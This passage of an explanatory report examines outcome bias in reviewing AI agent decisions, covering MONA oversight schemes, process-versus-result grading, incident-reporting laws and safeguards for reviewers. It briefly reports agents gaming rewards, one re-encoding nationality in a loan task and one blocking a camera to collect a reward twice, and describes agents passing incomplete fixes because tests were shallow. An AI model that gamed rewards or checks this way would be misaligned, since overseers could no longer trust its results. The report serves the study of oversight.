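These results don't conflict with the research on outcome bias, because what the customers learned mostly didn't depend on luck. The chatbot could see product features that the customers couldn't, so a disappointing purchase was evidence about something the chatbot had known when it gave its advice. Some product listings left out a feature, though, so the chatbot didn't know about it either. A customer might then buy an unsuitable product after honest advice, and a rating given afterwards could punish the chatbot for bad luck.

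Farquhar and colleagues reply that showing evaluators the consequences helps against flattery and false claims, which take only one step. But they say it creates a risk when an agent can work toward a good-looking result over several steps. Their example is the loan experiment, in which the agent went back to encoding nationality once its reward depended on an outcome. For future systems much more capable than people, they recommend giving approval in advance and using other methods to catch one-step deception. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

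There are options between these two, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer approves a step if it would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does.
3. The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulation, and uses the result.
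5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The overseer uses the real result, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The later options let an agent discover better strategies, but also more ways to cheat. Liang and colleagues' method would belong in the second half of the list because it relies on simulated consequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests part of this range in a simple grid world. It reproduces an experiment in which an agent can block a camera to collect the same reward twice, and reports that the agent never did so under MONA with ideal approval. It treats the idea that safety declines steadily along the list as a conjecture.

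Neither side of this debate is mainly about luck. A simulation can remove the effect of luck only if the evaluator sees many runs. An evaluator who sees one simulated outage after a sound decision to delete something can be misled as easily as one who sees a real outage.

### Scoring process and result separately

Some evaluations of AI agents now score how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. Sahoo and colleagues studied 1,815 attempts by eight models, most now superseded, to fix real software problems. For each problem, they merged several successful attempts into a map of known ways to solve it. They scored every other attempt on how well it matched the map and how sensibly it moved from reading code to changing and testing it.

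Of the 1,136 attempts that passed, 122 (10.7%) had such low scores that Sahoo and colleagues call them "lucky passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. "Lucky" here means that the agent worked badly, not that it passed because of a chance event. In 42 of the lucky passes, the agent kept trying similar changes until one worked. In another 41, it fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests didn't check the rest.

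The label also covers some attempts that may deserve no criticism. In 15 of the 122 cases, the agent had found a valid solution that differed from the known ones. A method that compares decisions with past successes will tend to mark down original ones, as it would have done with AlphaGo's move 37.

More than half of the failed attempts (54.9%) stayed fairly close to a known solution. These all had process scores of at least 40 out of 100, while every lucky pass scored below 37 before a bonus for passing was added. A reviewer who looked only at results would have ranked every lucky pass above all of these failures. But the process score also depends partly on results. Sahoo and colleagues built their maps only from attempts that passed, and they chose the weights for one version of the score to best separate passes from failures.

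*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating out luck. It describes a system that grades agents that use websites, giving a process score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent loses no process points if a product is sold out or a website requires a login the agent doesn't have, but it does lose points for picking the wrong product, giving up after one attempt or claiming a success that didn't happen.

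Measures of process and outcome often differ. On the web tasks in WebTailBench, an agent running on GPT-5 did well on process in 63.5% of its attempts but achieved the user's goal in only 39.9%. So in at least 23.6% of attempts, the agent worked well but the user didn't get what they wanted. A company that reviewed all of these as agent errors would waste much of its effort.

Process is harder to judge than results, though. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement between human graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 for results but only 0.36 to 0.45 for process. Seeing the system's reasoning also led graders to change 16.6% of their verdicts on results, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures the graders had missed, but some graders may have deferred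 to the system.

Someone who has both scores still has to decide how to combine them. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, describe a system that creates practice tasks for agents and grades the attempts. One language model judges the process, a second compares the answer with the correct one, and a third combines their findings into a reward:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
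| Strong process | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Weak process | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.3 |

If a broken tool or missing data stopped the agent, the third model is instructed to grade only the work up to that point.

A weak process with a right answer gets at least as much credit as a strong process with a wrong one. That is defensible for the tasks Noronha and colleagues describe, such as calculating a supplier's on-time delivery rate from a table, because the data determine the answer and a wrong answer usually means the agent made a mistake.

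The same table would score individual deletions unfairly, since a sound deletion that failed would earn about 0.4 and an unsound one that succeeded about 0.6. Over many attempts, sound deletions would still earn more. Using the middle of each range, they would average 0.92 and unsound ones 0.51, provided the judge could tell them apart. These rewards could therefore work in training and still be a poor way to audit a single decision.

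These three systems check whether the agent followed sensible steps, and two of them do not penalize it for obstacles it could not control, but none calculates whether a risk was worth taking. An agent that looked through a recently opened folder, deleted it neatly and confirmed that it was gone might get a high process score for an unsound decision. To grade that decision, a reviewer would also need to know the 20% chance of failure and how much harm an outage would cause.

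### Laws that start a review from harm

Laws now partly determine which cases involving the largest AI developers are reviewed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these incidents include a catastrophic risk that materializes and a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

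Other duties in the law don't depend on an incident. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Developers do this work themselves, so the assessments are not independent audits. From 2027 the office will also produce a report on the incidents it receives, but it will cover only reported incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The public can't request the original reports, which go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed.

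New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the responsible state office must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public. Developers must also produce safety plans and transparency reports whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the final law leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

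Starting from incidents makes sense for a small office that wants to find faults, for the same reason that reviewing failed deletions turns up more unsound ones. But what the office sees then depends partly on luck. If a developer carelessly loses control of a model, the event fits California's description of a loss-of-control incident when someone gets hurt, but not when the same carelessness happens to hurt nobody.

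Incident counts are an even weaker guide to which developer is safer, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and another has a 4% chance. The safer one has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, and the riskier one has about a 66% chance. A clean record over a decade would therefore be only weak evidence that a developer was the safer of the two.

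## Safeguards for reviewers, and how to test them

A reviewer who doesn't know how a decision turned out can't grade it by its result. In outcome-blind review, the reviewer sees only a record of the situation when the decision was made, which covers what the agent asked to do, what it knew, what it could have looked up and, if known, the odds. Other safeguards try to reduce outcome bias in reviewers who already know the result.

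### Hiding the result

Blinding reviewers to outcomes prevents luck from causing them to grade two decisions with the same record differently, but it doesn't ensure that either grade is right. It would not have corrected the preference of Baron and Hershey's participants for a useless X-ray. The die-rolling game also provides only weak evidence that blinding makes people respond more to effort.

Blinding also fails if the reviewer can guess the result. If a company reviews only outages, every reviewer knows that the deletion failed. Adding one successful deletion for each failed one helps, but a reviewer who knows about the mix will still put the chance of failure at 50%, even though only 8% of the agent's deletions fail. Drawing cases at random from the log avoids this, but reviewers will find fewer mistakes.

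Crossing out a result can itself be a clue. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict diagnoses from written case summaries. It was right 49.1% of the time with the names of diagnoses left in, and 52.5% of the time when a placeholder replaced them, because the placeholder marked where a diagnosis had been. Deleting the names without a placeholder avoided this problem. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a black bar at the end of a log may infer that it covers an outage.

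### Four safeguards for reviewers who know the result

Reviewers often already know what happened. Kneer and Skoczeń tested four ways to reduce the effect of that knowledge. They used the story of the flooded farm and another about a man who tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. He either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. The table gives the effect of the bad ending on blame and punishment, as Cohen's d.

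| Safeguard | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Speeding: blame | Speeding: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimating the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Reading both possible endings, then learning which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Judging the lucky and the unlucky person side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |
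| Hearing an expert state the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, an early estimate reduced the effect of the ending on punishment but did not significantly reduce its effect on blame, negligence or the judged chance of harm. The other three safeguards significantly reduced all four effects. Kneer and Skoczeń consider the expert the most effective safeguard, but in the speeding story the effect on punishment was larger with the expert than with any other safeguard. They tested most of the safeguards in separate experiments, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance or different participants.

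### Forecasts and reasons written down in advance

Estimating the risk early may have helped so little because participants were free to give a higher number after learning that the houses had flooded. By contrast, a forecast that the overseer writes down before approving a deletion stops them from misremembering what they thought and gives the reviewer a figure that the outage can't have influenced.

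The expert in the flood story gave such a figure, but after the flood. A real expert who testifies after an outage knows it happened, and so may overestimate how likely it was. A forecast written beforehand avoids that problem, though it may be wrong for other reasons. An overseer could write 1% every time, so the company has to compare the forecasts with how often deletions fail.

An overseer who fears blame might also write 20% for every old folder and approve the deletion anyway, so that nobody can say they missed the risk. Scoring forecasts discourages this. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and lower scores are better. If the real risk is 5%, a forecast of q has an average score of

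0.05 × (1 - q)² + 0.95 × q²

If the true risk is 5%, the expected Brier score is 0.0475 for an honest forecast of 5% and 0.07 for a padded forecast of 20%, where lower is better. The score for a single deletion still depends on luck, so only the average over many forecasts is useful.

Written reasons help a reviewer see what the overseer considered or missed. But writing them takes time, and an overseer who has to justify every approval may repeat the same sentence. A company could ask for reasons only when the stakes are high or the forecast is close to the break-even chance of 9.1%.

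### Imagining a different result

According to Roese and Vohs, the one consistently effective remedy for hindsight bias is to have people explain how things could have turned out otherwise. This counters the habit of stopping at the first explanation that fits. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, clinicians who had learned the correct diagnosis in a case showed less hindsight bias, though still some, if they first gave a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true.

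Other evidence is less encouraging. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors found the city liable about as often whether or not the judge asked them to think of other ways things could have gone, and the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller bias in studies that tried to reduce it. This may be because jurors can ignore a request to think of alternatives, whereas the clinicians had to produce reasons and Kneer and Skoczeń showed their participants the other ending. No experiment has compared these methods directly, so this is a guess.

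Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. When people try to list ten ways an event could have ended differently, they find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that the actual result was bound to happen. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

The kind of alternative a reviewer imagines also matters. A reviewer who thinks "The service could easily have kept running, because hardly anyone uses folders this old" is paying attention to the odds. But the thought "If the agent had read the settings file, the service would have kept running" gives the reviewer a neat cause for the outage, and Roese and Vohs report that such explanations increase hindsight bias. Reviewers should therefore explain on the review form how the same deletion could have ended well before they consider what else the agent could have done.

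### Comparing lucky and unlucky cases

Side-by-side comparison worked well against outcome bias for Kneer and Machery, and later for Kneer and Skoczeń, but it increased the bias in *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Participants evaluated someone with fair intentions whose choice led to a bad result, someone with selfish intentions whose choice led to a good one, or both together. The researchers had predicted that seeing both would help people focus on intentions, but people who saw both gave more weight to results than those who saw only one.

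The same thing happened when participants rewarded and punished the two people, and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with them again. In another experiment, participants recommending how to divide funds between investment managers were more biased when they compared the managers than when they considered each one separately. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results reduced the bias in people who made comparisons. Sezer and colleagues suggest that comparing had made it harder to attend to intentions.

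Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report where their data came from, the other three authors state that Gino collected none of the data for this paper. Ting Zhang writes that she and Ovul Sezer collected and analyzed all of it. The authors did not answer the website's questions about access to the raw data.

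The two sets of findings can both be right, because the pairs differed. Kneer and Skoczeń's two farmers behaved identically, so anyone comparing them could see that only luck separated them. In Sezer and colleagues' pairs, the better intentions came with the worse result, and results may have been easier to compare than intentions. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that deleting an old folder caused an outage and deleting a recent one didn't could easily judge the two decisions by the outage alone.

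If a company uses comparisons, it should pair each decision with an identical record that has the other result. Real pairs like this are rare, but the company can create one by changing the last line of the log. The comparison only exposes an inconsistency, though. Suppose a reviewer fails a deletion that went wrong, then notices that they would have passed it if it had succeeded. They can make the two grades consistent by raising one or lowering the other, and the lower grade may be the wrong one.

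### Warnings and split trials

Warnings and instructions to ignore the result are easy to give but mostly don't work, as Fischhoff found with students and Kamin and Rachlinski found with jurors. Kneer and Skoczeń also cite a 1996 study by Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell in which explaining hindsight bias to participants failed to reduce it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it either. According to Roese and Vohs, an early meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but a later one with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise found no relation.

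Language models may respond better: rewording Nakayashiki's instructions made several of them less likely to learn the wrong lesson from a chance failure.

A court can split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear how badly anyone was hurt. No experiment appears to have tested whether this reduces outcome bias. If the severity of an injury affects jurors as it affected the anesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' study, hiding it should help.

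But a split trial usually can't hide that something went wrong, because the lawsuit itself tells jurors that someone claims to have been harmed. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors would still have known about the flood even in a split trial. The court also has to hold two hearings, and evidence about the injury is sometimes needed to prove what the defendant did. A company can split its reviews more easily. One team can grade the decision without knowing the damage, while another team that does know it works out what to pay the customer.

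### Correcting the ratings afterwards

When biased ratings already exist, a company may try to remove the bias by calculation. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, developed a method for cases such as student ratings of courses, which tend to be higher when students get good grades. They treat each rating as a sum:

rating = true quality of the course + bias due to the student's grade + random noise

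The university doesn't know how large the bias is, but it expects a student with a higher grade to be biased at least as favorably as one with a lower grade. The method finds the course qualities and biases that best fit the ratings while keeping the biases in this order. A penalty, λ, limits how much of the ratings the method attributes to bias. With an infinite penalty, the method returns the ordinary average for each course, and with no penalty it attributes as much as it can to bias. To choose λ, the method sets some ratings aside and checks which value predicts them best.

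Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true qualities as ratings accumulate when the ratings contain only bias or only noise. For ratings that contain both, they tested the estimates on simulated and partly simulated data.

Knowing only the direction of a bias is sometimes not enough to remove it. Suppose reviewers grade two agents out of 100 and take off 30 points whenever a deletion fails:

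| Agent | True quality | Grades after successes | Grades after failures | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 40, 40, 40 | 47.5 |
| B | 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 30 | 52.5 |

B has the higher average because A was unlucky. Wang and colleagues' method would leave both averages unchanged whatever the value of λ, because they are already consistent with the assumption that failures lower grades. Every failed deletion is graded below its agent's average and every successful one above it. Comparing the agents separately on successes and on failures correctly shows that A is 10 points better, but only because the reviewers penalized both agents equally.

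Both corrections have a more serious problem when results are informative, because they may remove real differences in quality. The model assumes that each course has one true quality, so it can treat any difference linked to students' grades as bias. But an agent's deletions vary in quality, and the unsound ones fail more often, so a reviewer who correctly grades unsound deletions lower will also tend to grade failed ones lower.

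### Grading twice

The main objection to blinding reviewers to the outcome is that it withholds evidence they could fairly use. An outage might reveal that the agent had read a warning and ignored it, and a reviewer who isn't told about the outage won't find that out. *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, lists as an open question how to get evaluators to use the relevant information in a result without misusing the rest.

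A two-stage review is one possible answer:

1. The reviewer reads the decision-time record, grades the decision, estimates the chance of failure and locks both answers.
2. The reviewer learns the result and reads any investigation that followed.
3. The reviewer may change the grade only by naming a fact that the result exposed and that the agent knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it made the decision.

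A reviewer might justify a change by pointing out that a settings file on the same server listed the deleted folder, if the file existed before the deletion and the agent could have read it. Saying that the folder was obviously important would not justify a change.

The reviewer then has to ask how much the fact should have mattered across all such decisions, not just this one. Suppose a search of the settings files would reveal 60% of the old folders still in use and never flag an unused one. It would prevent three of the five failures expected in 100 deletions, raising the expected value of a deletion from 0.45 to 0.75 before counting the effort of searching. If that effort would reduce the value by less than 0.30, skipping the search was a mistake. If it would reduce the value by more, deleting the folder without a search was the better choice, even though a search would have prevented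 this outage.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision even when the reviewer can't name a fact that it revealed. When the log doesn't show how old a folder was, one failure lowers the probability that the deletion was sound from 80% to 50%, but the reviewer couldn't act on that under the rule in the third step. The company can treat the failure as a reason to look for the missing date, and change the grade if it turns up. If the date is lost, the company can still judge the agent by counting failures over many deletions, though it won't know whether this deletion was sound.

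Investigating failures more closely than successes creates its own bias, as the supervisors' feedback at Erasmus suggests. To keep the second stage fair, the company should investigate some successful deletions just as thoroughly. It could also give the named fact and the original record to another reviewer who doesn't know the result, and ask whether the fact changes the grade.

Requiring a specific fact may also help the agent learn what to do differently. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, AI systems that had made a medical error fixed it at the next step 24.8% of the time when told only to reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when the correction explained the problem. But they also went on to make new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decisions more often after explained corrections, in 30.2% of cases compared with 19.7% when told only to reconsider.

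Nobody appears to have tested the whole two-stage procedure. The evidence for it comes from experiments on its parts. Because it takes more work than a single review, it would make most sense for decisions that could lead to someone losing their job or a company changing its rules.

### Getting a clean record

Neither blinding nor a second stage can repair a record that someone wrote or selected after the event. Two November 2026 studies of clinical AI show how hard it is to get a record without this problem.

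Zhu and colleagues traced where hindsight enters the cases that researchers use to test diagnostic agents. When an agent orders a test the patient never had, a model called the simulator makes up the result, and it is often given the final diagnosis. Giving simulators the diagnosis made it only slightly easier to recognize from their laboratory results, by at most 1.4 percentage points, although test builders have worried mostly about this source of hindsight.

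Much more of the extra information came from the case descriptions. A filter rejected about a third of the summaries for giving away the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a word for it. On average, six agents that could order tests scored 7.2 points higher starting from a summary than from information recorded on arrival, and 12.5 points higher starting from the history in the discharge notes. The agents' ranking hardly changed, so a record with some hindsight in it may still be good enough for comparing agents, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a particular decision was sound.

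Filling gaps in a record after the outcome is known carries a similar risk. Some patients' real test results were normal even though their disease usually makes them abnormal. One simulator changed 61% of these results to typical abnormal ones when it was given the patient's later history and diagnosis, and 39% when it was given only the patient's main complaint. An engineer who reconstructs a missing log entry after an outage might also write down what normally leads to one.

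*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* instead graded each decision at the point it was made. For its hospital cases, a model split the notes into events, quoted the source for each and worked out the day doctors could have known about it. The AI systems then received the evidence day by day. When the timing was unclear, the researchers released an item on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it too early.

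A language model judged each decision without access to later evidence or the identity of the system that had made it. A separate pass used the later evidence, but only to check for invented facts, claims about results that weren't available yet and reliance on hindsight. This separation lets later evidence expose a false claim without directly affecting the grade.

The researchers had to infer the timing of 345 of the 999 items in the hospital records, and 201 of the 361 intermediate decision points depended on inferred times. Leaving those points out raised the share of unacceptable decisions only from 30.3% to 32.2%, which suggests that the inferred times did little harm.

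The judge and the physicians who checked it all knew the patient's final diagnosis, which is a larger gap in the blinding. The judge had instructions not to penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. But the study didn't test a judge without the diagnosis for comparison, so we can't tell from it how well the instructions worked.

Reviewers can disagree even when they have a clean record. In a pilot study, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on which were unacceptable was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.04). The judge had already flagged all 50 as errors, so few were easy to agree on, which tends to lower kappa.

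For a software agent, much of this work is avoidable. When the agent acts, a company can save the agent's request, and everything the agent had read, in a log that nobody can edit later. Saving what the agent could have found but didn't look for is harder, because it takes a copy of the surrounding system, such as the settings files, from before the deletion. Copies cost money to store, and the company has to make them for all deletions, or a random sample, because it can't know in advance which ones will go wrong.

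### Measuring a reviewer's bias

A company can measure its reviewers' outcome bias by sending them records that differ only in the result. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, read that deleting a folder broke a service, and the others read that nothing happened. Both versions should include the complete log, with the folder's age and the usual failure rate. They should also be equally long, because an extra paragraph about the outage could introduce new facts.

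Suppose reviewers grade 100 records in each version and pass 70% of the deletions that succeeded but only 55% of those that failed. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.068

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. If both pass rates had been 62%, the margin would have been about the same, and the company could not have ruled out a bias of 13 points.

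An audit of this size would also miss a real gap of 15 points about 40% of the time. An audit needs about 160 records per version to detect such a gap 80% of the time, and about 700 per version to measure it to within 5 points.

Using the same 100 records in both versions makes the test more precise because it removes differences in how hard the cases are. If 50 records pass in both versions, 25 fail in both, 20 pass only when the deletion succeeded and 5 pass only when it failed, the gap is still 15 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 9. Different people should grade the two versions, but a language model can grade both if it does so in separate sessions with no shared memory.

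The test should include both sound and unsound deletions, and the company should check how often reviewers tell them apart, because a reviewer who passes every record would show no gap but catch no unsound deletions. A third version of each record that leaves out the result would show whether failures lower grades or successes raise them.

If the log is not fully reliable, a small gap may be fair. With the earlier log, which was wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer should put the chance that the deletion was sound at about 98% after a success and 90% after a failure. Both deletions should pass on a pass-or-fail scale, so a 15-point gap in pass rates would still be a sign of bias.

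Reviewers may resent being misled by made-up results, and a false outage in a real person's file could damage that person's career. The company can tell reviewers in advance that some records are tests, and keep the test grades out of anyone's evaluation.

To test a safeguard, the company needs four groups of records, one for each result with the safeguard and one for each result without it. It then compares the gap in grades between results with the safeguard to the same gap without it. The margin of error on this comparison is wider than on either gap alone, at about 19 points with 100 records in each group. Showing that a safeguard cuts a 15-point bias in half would take about 1,300 records per group for a good chance of success, or more than 5,000 grades in all. A language model can produce that many grades cheaply, but few companies could ask their human reviewers to do so.
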